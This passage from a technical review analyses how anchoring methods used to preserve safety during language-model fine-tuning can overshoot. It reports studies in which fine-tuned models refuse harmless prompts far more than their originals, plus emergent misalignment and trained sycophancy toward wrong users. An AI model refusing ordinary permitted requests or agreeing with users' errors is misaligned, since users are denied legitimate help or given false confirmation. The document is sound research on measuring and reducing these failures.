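| LDIFS | Activations at several layers | Fine-tuning data | Original's activations | Behaviour on all other prompts |
| First-token constraint | Rise in the probability of wanted tokens, mainly the first five | Fine-tuning data | Original's probabilities | Later tokens; behaviour on all other prompts |
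| SafeInstr | Probability of stored refusals | Stored harmful prompts | Refusal texts, usually external | Answers to harmless prompts; any rise in refusals |
| Lisa | Probability of stored refusals, with a limit on weight drift | Stored alignment data | Refusal texts, usually external | Answers to harmless prompts; any rise in refusals |
| DER, Alssum and colleagues' version | Logits | Stored unsafe prompts | Original's logits | Answers to harmless prompts |
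| A-GEM | Average loss on stored examples | Stored safety examples | No higher than the original's loss | Any fall in that loss; shifts between subjects; answers to harmless prompts |
| SafeLoRA | Direction of the weight updates | None | Subspace from the difference between aligned and unaligned weights | Distance and sense of movement within the subspace |
| RefusalGuard | Part of each hidden-state edit in the refusal directions | Fine-tuning data | Zero | All other directions |
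| STR | Logits of "I", "cannot" and "can't" | Fine-tuning data | Original's logits | Logits of all other tokens |
| PACT | Relative probabilities of 50 safety tokens | Fine-tuning data | Reweighted, partly prompt-free version of the original's probabilities | All other tokens |

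## How an anchor can make a model refuse more than its original

An anchor pulls the model back toward the original, but the anchored model may not end up between the original and the plain fine-tune. There is a proof that it does when the anchor is a penalty on output probabilities, but the proof applies less broadly than it seems to.

### A penalty that stays between the data and the original

Take a single input. Let $p$ be the distribution of outputs in the fine-tuning data, $p_0$ the original model's distribution and $\pi$ the distribution of the model in training. With a KL penalty toward the original, training minimises

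$$J(\pi)=-\sum_y p(y)\log\pi(y)+\lambda\sum_y p_0(y)\log\frac{p_0(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

Part of the penalty, $\lambda\sum_y p_0(y)\log p_0(y)$, doesn't depend on $\pi$ and so has no effect on the answer. What remains is

$$-\sum_y\big[p(y)+\lambda p_0(y)\big]\log\pi(y).$$

This is $1+\lambda$ times an ordinary cross-entropy with a blended target. A cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches its target, so the optimum is

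$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{p(y)+\lambda\,p_0(y)}{1+\lambda}.$$

The result predates today's large language models. *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2013) used such a penalty to adapt a speech recogniser to small sets of new recordings, and showed that adding the penalty is equivalent to changing the training target.

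Suppose the original model refuses a request with probability 0.10, none of the responses to it in the fine-tuning data are refusals, and $\lambda=1$. The optimal refusal probability is then 0.05. With $\lambda=9$ it is 0.09, and no value of $\lambda$ takes it above 0.10. On that input, this penalty can leave the model refusing too rarely, but it can't by itself make the model refuse more than the original.

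Kaczér and colleagues' penalty reverses the two distributions, which changes the formula. But if the only outcomes are refusing and answering, the optimum still lies between the two rates, because moving further outside that range increases both terms. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) builds the blend directly into the target, as $(1-\alpha)$ times the model's current distribution plus $\alpha$ times the fine-tuned one. Its reference point is the current model, not the original. With $\alpha=0.5$, an ideal run would take the refusal probability in the example from 0.10 to 0.05, then 0.025, and so on, drifting toward zero but never rising above the original's.

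The guarantee holds only for one choice on one input. A refusal is several tokens long, and a token-level penalty blends each token separately. Suppose the original model always opens with "I" and then continues with "cannot" 10% of the time, while responses in the data open with "I" 10% of the time and then always continue with "cannot". The refusal rate is 10% in both cases. With $\lambda=1$, the blended model gives each of the two tokens a probability of 0.55, so it refuses 30% of the time. This example is contrived, but the guarantee can also fail in more ordinary ways.

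### Targets that refuse more often than the original

The optimum lies between the original model and the data, so if refusals are more frequent in the data than in the original's responses, the penalty still allows the trained model to refuse more than the original. Stored refusals can cause this because replaying them without a penalty pushes the refusal probability toward 1. Suppose the original refuses a request 80% of the time, and a developer stores that request with a refusal written by another model. Adding a KL penalty with $\lambda=1$ on the same prompt lowers the optimum only to 0.9, so the model refuses more than the original even when training works exactly as designed.

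Using the original model's own responses avoids this only if nobody filters them. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) sampled 64 responses from each of two safety-trained Llama models to each of 5,000 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests written to get around refusals. They kept the prompts that had produced both harmful and safe responses, and trained each model on one of its own safe responses to each prompt. If a model responds safely to a prompt 90% of the time, an unfiltered sample of its responses would be 90% safe on average, but the filtered sample is 100% safe, so the training target is stricter than the original model's behavior.

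A method can also look for prompts on which the original and the target disagree. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose such a method for keeping a model safe during task fine-tuning. It scores each stored example by how much more strongly the reference response signals refusal than the model's own response does, then trains on the examples with the largest gaps. In a preliminary test, they paired harmful prompts with one stock refusal. For all three of their models, training on prompts the model had answered harmfully lowered the attack success rate more than training on prompts it already refused.

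In an ablation with 100 selected examples from the Aegis safety dataset, Llama-3-8B answered 2.0% of the requests in the DirectHarm4 benchmark, compared with 12.75% for the original model. Mistral-7B answered 3.0%, compared with 65.5% for its original. A developer might well want these changes, especially for Mistral, but they repair the original model's behaviour instead of preserving it.

External targets can also make a model refuse too little. When Zhang and colleagues mixed in random examples from another safety dataset, BeaverTails, at one for every hundred task examples, Llama-3's average attack success rate (ASR) was 59.2%, compared with 20.2% after plain fine-tuning. They attribute the increase to noisy data in BeaverTails. In reply to a question about slipping an insect into someone's food, one of the dataset's reference responses explains how to get a friend to eat one.

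Repeating the same refusal may also damage the model. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports two control runs with refusals as targets, one using a single refusal text and the other using 154. The run that used answers had 1,000 distinct texts. The paper leaves the control unresolved. A model that refuses indiscriminately passes every safety metric in the study, so a good score could mean preserved safety or a lost ability to respond selectively. The runs also differ in both the content and the variety of their targets, so we can't tell from them which matters.

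### Weight penalties when weights interact

A weight penalty gives a similar guarantee for a model with one weight. If the original value is 0 and the task's best value is 1, a quadratic penalty leaves the weight somewhere from 0 to 1. With two weights this can already fail. Let the original be $a=b=0$ and let the task loss be

$$(a+b-1)^2+b^2,$$

which is lowest at $a=1$, $b=0$. Now add the penalty $a^2+b^2$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2a+b=1$ and $a+3b=1$, so $a=0.4$ and $b=0.2$. The second weight is 0 in the original and 0 in the plain fine-tune, but 0.2 in the anchored model. The penalty charges for squares, so two small changes cost less than one large one, and $b$ takes over some of the work that $a$ would otherwise have done. If refusals depend on $b$, they have moved in a direction that neither the original nor the task called for.

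Behaviour can leave the range even when every weight stays inside it. Statisticians call this the discrepant posterior phenomenon, which Chen, Gong and Xie (2020) analyse for Bayesian estimates in *Geometric Conditions for the Discrepant Posterior Phenomenon and Connections to Simpson’s Paradox*. In one of their examples, the difference between two success rates is 0.06 in the prior and 0.07 in the data, but 0.17 in the combined estimate. Each rate lands between its prior value and its data value, but the prior for one is much stronger, so that rate stays closer to its prior value and the gap between the two widens.

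The parallel with elastic weight consolidation is close. That method's bell curve is a Gaussian prior, the kind that Chen, Gong and Xie mostly study, and it holds some weights much more firmly than others. They also show that if the prior, the data and the combined estimate don't lie on one line, some linear combination of the parameters always falls outside the range between its prior and data values. A network has so many weights that some of its behaviours will almost certainly fall outside that range. We can't tell from the theory whether refusal is one of them, or whether it would move up or down, and refusal in a real network isn't a linear function of the weights.

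### How refusal spreads to harmless prompts

Even a penalty that works perfectly on its own inputs may not constrain the model on others. Training on harmful prompts can raise refusals of harmless ones because the same weights process both. Suppose a model computes a refusal score for each request by adding one weight if the purpose is harmful and another if the verb is violent. A request for help with killing a neighbour has both features, while a question about killing a frozen process has only the verb. One training step on the first request raises each weight by $\delta$, so its refusal score goes up by $2\delta$ and the harmless question's score goes up by $\delta$. The score of an arithmetic problem, which has neither feature, doesn't change.

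Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, apply the same reasoning to language models, as the basis for a training method they call contrastive refinement. After one step on prompt $x$ with response $y$, the change at another prompt $x'$ is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $G$ is the gap between the model's current probabilities on $x$ and the target. The kernel $K$ measures how much a weight change made for $x$ also moves the logits at $x'$. In the toy model, $K$ would be 2 for the harmful request itself, 1 for the frozen process and 0 for arithmetic. $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. Lu and colleagues apply the formula only to the first token of a response, which they expect to largely determine whether the model refuses.

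They estimated $K$ during safety training for 25 harmful, 25 borderline and 25 ordinary prompts. $K$ between harmful and borderline prompts stayed high throughout, so ordinary training did little to separate them. They also trained three models without prior safety training on 20,000 everyday instructions and 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts. The models learned to refuse most harmful prompts, but also refused more than 20% of borderline ones. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing one innocent question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% in the early and middle part of training.

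Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, try to identify what the prompts share. They define a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training prompt once the cues to harmful intent are removed. For example, removing those cues from a request for help making a fake testimonial video leaves the request to make a video and the phrase "Can you help me". Training the model to refuse the original request teaches it to associate both with refusal. To test the idea, they had GPT-4o write a harmless version of each harmful prompt, then three paraphrases that moved progressively further from it.

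One test used a Llama 3 model that had been stripped of its refusals. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the triggers. After training on a mixture that gave harmless data 80% of the weight in the loss, it refused 71.4% of the triggers, 64.3% of the second-level paraphrases and 45.4% of the most distant ones. With no harmless data, the rates fell only from 100% to 96.4%. So a prompt's resemblance to the triggers matters, but the model trained on refusals alone refused nearly everything in the test, however distant.

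If shared wording causes the spread, harmless examples with the same wording should limit it better than generic ones. Xue and colleagues compared 248 harmless prompts made from the triggers with about 22,000 from Alpaca. The most relevant model they started from was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training. With the Alpaca data, it refused 51.2% of school mathematics problems, up from 0.2%, and 99.9% of OR-Bench's hard set, a large collection of borderline prompts, up from 4.9%. With the matched data, it refused 1.0% and 55.3%. Word problems have little in common with harmful requests, so a 51% refusal rate suggests that refusing had become almost a default. The exact rates deserve some caution because Xue and colleagues counted refusals by keyword and, in this experiment, trained the model to begin complying and then refuse, but the gap between the two kinds of harmless data is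 very large.

They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty toward a reference model, and this didn't prevent the spread. With Alpaca as the harmless data, the stripped Llama 3 model's refusals on the hard set rose from 16.8% to 98.5%. For a reward $r$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimum on a training prompt is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If the reference model refuses 10% of the time, the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for answering, and $\beta=0.5$, then the odds of refusing rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the refusal rate becomes 45%. A stronger penalty would make the rise smaller, but the refusal rate would still go up because the reward favors refusing.

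Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, ask why the spread can persist even when the training data includes borderline prompts with correct, helpful answers. They look at the difference

$$m=\log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x)-\log p_\theta(\text{helpful answer}\mid x)$$

for a borderline prompt $x$. Let $\bar g$ be the combined gradient from the harmful examples, and let $g_{\text{ref}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ be the gradients that would train $x$ toward the refusal and toward the helpful answer. One small step along the harmful examples' gradient changes $m$ by about

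$$\eta\,\langle g_{\text{ref}}-g_{\text{help}},\,\bar g\rangle.$$

This is positive whenever $\bar g$ is better aligned with $g_{\text{ref}}$ than with $g_{\text{help}}$, which was generally the case in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients from harmful examples were also similar to each other and lay mostly in a few directions, so they added up over training. The gradients from borderline examples pointed in many directions and partly cancelled. Refusals are repetitive, which probably explains some of this.

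They also observed that the model's internal activations for harmful and borderline prompts formed distinct groups at layer 13 but overlapped more and more in later layers. This evidence is weaker because it comes from two-dimensional projections, and groups that overlap in two dimensions may be easy to separate in the full space.

The formula describes only the push from harmful examples, which other examples in the same training run can outweigh. Chen, Hao and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts, and 100 borderline prompts with helpful answers. Without any special method, the fine-tuned model refused far less than its original, answering 66.0% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, up from 26.5%. On Gemma-7B, the same training lowered the share answered slightly, from 62.3% to 58.1%.

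### What the mix of training data does

Gupta and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on this, because they started from safety-trained models and reported the original models' results throughout. They trained on either the hardest half of the eligible jailbreaks or a random half. In two further runs, they alternated these jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks, each paired with one of the model's own helpful answers. A control run used only ordinary harmless prompts and the model's own responses to them. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

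| Training data | Harmful jailbreaks answered | Jailbreak-style harmless prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random jailbreaks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

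Training on jailbreaks alone raised the refusal rate on plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to 32–36%. Mixing in harmless prompts lowered it to 14–17%, still more than three times the original rate. In the smaller 3B model, the rate rose from 5.1% to 44–55% with jailbreaks alone and to 14–19% with the mix. The control run hardly changed the rate in either model, so the rise came from the jailbreak data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

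The harmless half of the mixture should have made the model refuse less. When Gupta and colleagues sampled responses from the 8B model, it refused the jailbreak-style harmless prompts 17.5% of the time. They kept only the responses that weren't refusals, so the target refusal rate on these prompts was zero. The model still ended up refusing more of them than before, so equal numbers of refusals and answers evidently don't cancel out.

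The table also shows the danger of tuning an anchor on ASR alone. Among the five models other than the control run, the lower a model's ASR, the more jailbreak-style harmless prompts it refused, and the 3B models show the same pattern. A developer who tried several penalty strengths or data mixtures and kept the one with the lowest ASR would have picked the most or second most over-cautious model on every column of harmless prompts in the 8B table. Each setting might be defensible, but choosing by ASR alone favours any setting that makes the model refuse more, whether or not the extra refusals are of harmful requests.

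*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) varied the mixture more finely while giving safety training to a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model that complied with nearly all harmful requests. Six separate runs used the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples, with the share of general instruction data rising from 10% to 60%. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 32.4% at a 10% share to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. Refusals of harmful prompts stayed at 100% up to a 30% share and ranged from 87.5% to 93.8% at higher shares.

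The fall from 32.4% to 5.9% is large enough to take seriously, but the later rise is only two prompts. The test had 34 harmless prompts and 16 harmful ones, with one run per setting, and Menezes and colleagues acknowledge that the rise could be noise. Raising the share of general examples from 10% to 60% also lengthened the training, because the number of other examples stayed fixed while the general ones went from about 200 to about 2,700. The longer training could account for part of the effect.

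Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of safety data during fine-tuning on school mathematics, and measured both ASR and refusals of XSTest's borderline prompts. For all three models, settings with lower ASR generally had more over-refusal. But adding more safety data didn't reliably lower ASR. With BeaverTails, more data made the models less safe, and with Aegis, a small amount helped greatly while larger amounts sometimes raised ASR again. So the choice of examples matters as well as their number.

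### How far this carries over to anchored fine-tuning

Only Zhang and colleagues studied preservation during task fine-tuning. The others did safety training, where the goal is more refusals. Both Gupta and colleagues and Chen, Hao and colleagues gave extra safety training to models that already had some. Lu and colleagues and Menezes and colleagues gave it to models with little or none, and Xue and colleagues used both kinds of model.

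The same mechanism should apply when refusals are used as an anchor, because a training step on a refusal has the same effect on nearby prompts whether the developer wants to add refusals or keep them. The proportions can also be the same. Lu and colleagues used 1,000 refusals among 20,000 other examples, and Alssum and colleagues replayed 250 among 5,000 mathematics problems. Training on 22,000 everyday instructions didn't keep Llama 2 answering borderline prompts, so training on a set of arithmetic problems probably won't either.

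The size of the effect carries over less well from safety training to replay. How much a stored refusal changes the model depends on the gap $G$ between the model's current behaviour and the target. In safety training this gap is large from the start. But a model that already refuses a prompt 99% of the time learns almost nothing from another refusal of it, so replay has a strong effect only once the new task has weakened that refusal.

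During anchored fine-tuning, the task also lowers the refusal score of borderline prompts while replay raises it, so the score could end up below or above the original. Suppose the task lowers the refusal score of harmful prompts by 3 points, replay restores all 3, and half of that increase spreads to borderline prompts, as in the toy model. If the task also lowered the borderline score by 3, that score ends 1.5 below the original, and the anchored model refuses too little. If the task lowered it by only 1, it ends 0.5 above the original, which is overshoot.

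Replay in general therefore probably won't raise refusals as much as Gupta and colleagues found. A rise that large is more plausible with a method like DataRx, which deliberately picks harmful prompts that the original model answers. On those prompts, the model's behavior is far from the refusals it is trained to give even before the new task has weakened its caution, so training on them makes it more cautious than the original from the first step.

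## What published tests of anchoring methods show

Published tests largely agree that many anchoring methods keep a fine-tuned model from answering harmful requests. Few of these tests report how often the original model refuses harmless prompts, so most cannot show whether the fine-tuned model also became more cautious than the original.

### Fewer harmful answers

Alssum and colleagues compared nine methods, six of them from continual learning. They safety-trained a pretrained Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school mathematics, film-review classification or Python coding. In a second set of runs, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful prompts with harmful answers. The table covers most of the methods. Each cell gives percentages for mathematics, film reviews and code, in that order, and a dash marks an unreported figure.

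| Method | ASR, clean data | ASR, 10% harmful data | Borderline prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tune | 66.0 / 6.2 / 46.4 | 76.7 / 78.3 / 86.9 | 1.3 / 1.0 / 0.9 |
| DER | 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.5 | 2.3 / 5.9 / 1.7 | 14.4 / 8.9 / 16.1 |
| Lisa | 0 / – / – | 1.8 / 6.6 / 1.2 | 18.0 / 8.5 / 23.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 2.1 / 4.3 | 2.7 / 2.1 / 4.3 | 3.0 / 1.4 / 2.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 1.6 / 0.4 | 16.6 / 15.0 / 6.8 | – |
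| EWC | 44.8 / 1.6 / 8.7 | – | – |
| SafeInstr | – | 5.8 / 6.4 / 7.2 | – |
| SafeLoRA | – | 24.4 / 72.4 / 35.5 | – |

With clean data, DER and A-GEM kept ASR below 2% on every task and lowered task performance by at most 2.8 points. EWC did well on film reviews, but after fine-tuning on mathematics the model still answered 44.8% of harmful requests, and EWC cut the coding score from 20.7% to 8.5%. Adding harmful data made A-GEM considerably less effective, which Alssum and colleagues attribute to the direct conflict between the harmful examples and the stored refusals.

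One set of figures in the LwF row may be a copying error. LwF's ASR is the same with and without harmful data on all three tasks, and so is its accuracy on mathematics and film reviews, but two training runs on different data almost never give identical results. When the harmful share rose to 20%, LwF's ASR on mathematics jumped to 55.6%. If the error is in the harmful-data column, LwF may be less safe than it looks.

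### Refusals of harmless prompts

The last column averages refusal rates over three sets of borderline prompts. Alssum and colleagues print these rates beside ASR figures that match the runs with 10% harmful data, so the refusal rates presumably come from those runs too. Since the plain fine-tune answered most harmful requests in those runs, its low refusal rate on harmless ones, about 1%, is unsurprising.

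The column can't be interpreted without the original model's own refusal rate, which is missing. If the original refused 15% of borderline prompts, then DER, at 14.4% after mathematics, preserved its behaviour almost exactly, and LwF, at 3.0%, lost most of its caution. If the original refused 3%, LwF preserved its behaviour and DER raised the refusal rate by 11 points. Alssum and colleagues judge LwF's trade-off the best of the three because they count every refusal of a harmless prompt against a method, which is a reasonable way to rank usefulness but doesn't measure preservation. Their safety training had included borderline prompts with helpful answers, which makes a low original rate more likely, but they would have had to test the original to confirm it.

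They also shrank DER's store of refusals from 250 to 50. On mathematics, this raised ASR only from 2.3% to 3.5%. They give no refusal rates for the smaller store, so it is unclear whether it also reduced over-refusal.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* compares six ways of repairing a model after fine-tuning. The researchers gave each model 1,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca and had Gemini 2.5 Pro count the refusals before and after the repair. They measured changes from the fine-tuned model, so the figures don't show how far refusal rates moved from those of the original model. Their own method, SPECTRA, changed the refusal rate by between −0.8 and +1.3 points. SafeMERGE, which blends some layers of the fine-tuned model with those of a safer one, raised it by 11 to 19 points. Activation addition, which adds a refusal direction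 to the model's activations as it runs, raised it by 89 to 99 points.

The larger figures are evidence of overshoot even without the original models' refusal rates. A refusal rate can't start below 0%, so a rise of 89 points means that the repaired model refuses at least 89% of everyday instructions. The originals, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it, are widely used chat models that certainly didn't refuse that many, so activation addition overshot, and SafeMERGE very probably did too. The small change under SPECTRA is weaker evidence that it didn't overshoot, because everyday instructions include few borderline prompts, where overshoot would appear first.

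### More refusals of harmful requests than the original

*A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, a software library that runs many protection and repair methods under one evaluation. Its main score is the average refusal rate over seven sets of mostly harmful prompts. The library computes the over-refusal rate on borderline prompts separately, so that a model can't raise its safety score by refusing them.

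One study fine-tuned four chat models on up to five harmless subjects each, giving 16 combinations. In 15 of them, the average refusal rate fell below the original model's. The size of the fall was hard to predict. Fine-tuning on coding data lowered the rate by 64.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B and by 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B.

For four of these combinations, they compare three kinds of protection or repair. The weight patch adds a "safety vector" to the fine-tuned model. Constrained retraining repeats the fine-tuning with a protection built in. Unlearning trains the fine-tuned model not to give harmful answers. The figures are average refusal rates.

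| Model and subject | Original | Plain fine-tune | Weight patch | Constrained retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Nine of the twelve protected models refuse more than their original did. In the first row, fine-tuning had lowered the model's refusal rate by 2.8 points, and the weight patch raised it by 19.2. This is a clear change in behaviour on harmful requests, and many developers would welcome it. It is unknown whether the change extends to harmless prompts, because Seth and colleagues give no over-refusal rates for these models. They warn that readers can't tell from the average whether refusals are appropriate or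 indiscriminate. The ability scores for the two coding rows are also incomplete, so a model there that refuses 99.1% of harmful prompts could be refusing nearly everything.

Two features of the comparison raise the numbers. The safety vector is the difference between the original model and a copy given further preference training for harmlessness, so the patch's target is not the original model. The table also reports the result with the highest refusal rate for each kind of repair.

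A stronger repair doesn't always produce more refusals, though. In a medical case study, a full-strength weight patch left a 3-billion-parameter Llama refusing only 13.5% of harmful prompts and damaged its medical knowledge. At a fifth of that strength, the same kind of patch raised refusals on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, from 57.5% to 72.0%, still below the original model's 87.0%.

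Their finance case study shows how a better score on one safety test can hide a worse score on another. They fine-tuned a model to assess loan applications, then repaired it and steered its activations. The resulting model refused 97.5% of generally harmful requests, compared with 91.5% for the original. But on prompts designed to draw out unfair lending, 83.3% of its responses justified decisions by protected attributes such as sex or religion, compared with 66.7% for the original. The lending percentages are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests a test of only 24 prompts, so the difference may amount to four responses.

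### Harmless prompts with the original included

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, ran the full three-model comparison on three sets of harmless prompts. They collected public fine-tunes of four chat models and applied the Safety Direction Adapter (SDA), a small weight edit that strengthens a direction taken from the original model's activations. They scored the models from 0 to 100, with higher scores for fewer refusals, so the table below subtracts each score from 100 to give a refusal rate. The SDA column is for the main version of the edit.

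| Original model | Original | Fine-tunes, average | Fine-tunes with SDA, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (8 fine-tunes) | 72.6% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4 fine-tunes) | 53.6% | 73.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (4 fine-tunes) | 64.9% | 68.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4 fine-tunes) | 55.4% | 58.9% | 66.5% |

The first row looks like recovery, since SDA restored 2.1 of the 2.6 points of refusals that the models had lost in fine-tuning. On harmful prompts, the same edit raised their average safety score to about 3.5 points above the original's, without making them refuse more harmless prompts.

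In the other three rows, the fine-tuned models refused more harmless prompts than the originals even before patching, and SDA added to the excess. Fine-tuning caused almost all of the 22-point excess for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For the 27-billion-parameter one, SDA contributed 7.6 of the 11.1 points. Comparing only the patched and unpatched models would have underestimated overshoot in all three families.

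Han and Takahashi also tested other patches. On the small Llama fine-tunes, SafetyLock, which adds safety directions to the activations as the model runs, raised refusals of harmless prompts to 83.8%, 11.2 points above the original. RESTA, which adds a safety vector to the weights, brought them to 68.4%, 4.2 points below the original. Of the 16 averages that can be compared with an original, ten are higher and six are lower. These cover six versions of SDA on each of the two small families, one on each of the larger families, and the two rival patches. In the most extreme case, the small Qwen fine-tunes refused 95.4% of harmless prompts with a version of SDA that also had the highest scores in its family on both kinds of harmful prompt.

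Individual fine-tunes sometimes differed from the averages. Vikhr-Instruct, one of the small Llama models, refused 0.5 points more harmless prompts than the original before SDA and 5.3 points more after it, although its family showed no overshoot on average. SDA finds its direction by contrasting the original's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. When Han and Takahashi replaced those harmless prompts with everyday instructions from Alpaca, Vikhr-Instruct ended up refusing 0.7 points fewer harmless prompts than the original. At least for this model, the overshoot therefore came from the choice of prompts used to find the direction, which was easy to change.

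The refusal rates above 50% are surprisingly high for unmodified chat models, even on difficult prompts, and labelling errors may account for part of them. The three judge models agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of responses. In one case, the majority labelled a response a refusal although it had begun to answer a question about Pikachu. Han and Takahashi treat the size of their differences as only a rough guide. The fine-tunes are also mixed, including a guardrail model and models stripped of their refusals, and each group of them has only one original model for comparison.

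Their finding that fine-tuning can itself make a model more cautious has some support. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmless conversations, without any anchor, and evaluated 235 variants across eleven categories of hazard. The Qwen variants became modestly safer and the Gemma variants much less safe, while Llama changed little and Mistral varied the most. Among training techniques, LoRA tended to maintain or improve safety, while those that train only an artificial prompt more often reduced it. A tester therefore can't assume that the plain fine-tune is the least cautious of the three models. Taraghi and colleagues also found that safety gains didn't reliably come with fairness gains, which fits the loan example.

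### Conserving too much, and conserving only the examples

An anchor can also fail by holding the model so close to the original that it can't learn the new task. Kaczér and colleagues found a clear case of this while studying emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. After plain fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave misaligned answers to 4% to 26% of open-ended questions on other subjects. With a KL penalty on the fine-tuning data, the rate was 0.4% to 2.2%, compared with 0.08% for the original model.

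They then tried the same KL penalty on harmless tasks, including algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The original model scored 0%, 1% and 0% on three tiers of these problems. Plain fine-tuning raised the scores to between 30% and 38%. With the penalty, they stayed at 0%, 1% and 0%, because it preserved the original meanings of the symbols and kept the model from learning the new ones. On problems with the usual meanings, the penalised model scored 48.2%, compared with 37.0% for the plain fine-tune.

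The KL penalty did not prevent the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model also scored 0% on this task, but the penalised model reached 44.6%, slightly more than the 41.6% reached by fine-tuning without the penalty. One possible reason is that the original was confident about ordinary arithmetic and uncertain about Faroese, and a KL penalty is largest when the fine-tuned model contradicts a confident prediction. Kaczér and colleagues do not settle how often real tasks would resemble the altered algebra. They used a single penalty strength on these tasks, so a weaker penalty might have allowed some learning of the algebra.

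Where the penalty applies probably matters as much as its strength. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues applied a KL penalty only to about 300 stored examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, which left the task data unconstrained. They trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere, as a stand-in for any behaviour that is acceptable only in one setting. Mixing the stored examples into the training data didn't help, and general alignment fell slightly. Giving the examples more weight improved alignment but made the model worse at the task. The KL penalty and direct preference optimization gave the best trade-offs of the seven methods they compared.

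Azarbal and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the model learns to reproduce the stored examples without keeping the behaviour they represent. In a small experiment to illustrate this, they taught a model to assign colours to points according to an accompanying word, then retrained it to swap the colours when the word was a positive emotion. Its accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data usually restored accuracy on that word and little else. Adding five words from a category generally restored accuracy on more words, but negative emotions, the category closest to the one being changed, remained the hardest to protect. If refusals behave the same way, stored examples will give the least protection to the refusals closest to the new task.

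Kaczér and colleagues had more success with mixing. They added harmless instructions and answers equal to 5% of the training data, or about 270 examples, and misalignment on other subjects fell to between 0.6% and 4.4%. That is nearly as good as the result from their KL penalty. Azarbal and colleagues used about as many examples, so variety may explain the difference in results. Kaczér and colleagues drew their examples from a broad dataset, and Azarbal and colleagues found that a more diverse set worked better in their own experiment.

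The gap between mixing and the KL penalty surprised one reader of Azarbal and colleagues' post. The reader argued that if the stored answers came from the original model, the penalty should be equivalent to giving those answers more weight. This is the blended target again, and the argument holds if the supply of such answers is unlimited. But it fails if people or other models wrote the answers, and with only 300 examples, the original model's full probabilities carry much more information than one written answer per prompt.

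In their second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on a mathematics dataset in which the user was always right. This taught the model to agree with users even when they were wrong. The researchers tried to prevent this with stored examples in which the assistant corrected mistakes about capital cities. The KL penalty again looked promising, but projecting the task gradients away from those of the stored examples did best. The results varied so much across six training runs that the ranking is uncertain.

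Kaczér and colleagues also tried replaying examples with harmless prompts, selecting those to which a misaligned model assigned much lower probability than an aligned one did. Many of the top examples were refusals. When they removed these, misalignment on other subjects fell further on all four datasets, from 2.4% to 0.8% on law for instance, and the model gave fewer incoherent answers. These are single runs, but they suggest that an anchor against broad misalignment doesn't need to include refusals.

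Neither study can show overshoot. In Kaczér and colleagues' study, the original model is misaligned only 0.08% of the time, which leaves almost no room to improve, and the main results don't include refusal rates. Azarbal and colleagues count an answer as aligned if it scores at least 80 out of 100, a threshold they chose because the original model never scored lower. The original is therefore 100% aligned by definition, and no anchored model can exceed that rate.

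### Which studies can show overshoot

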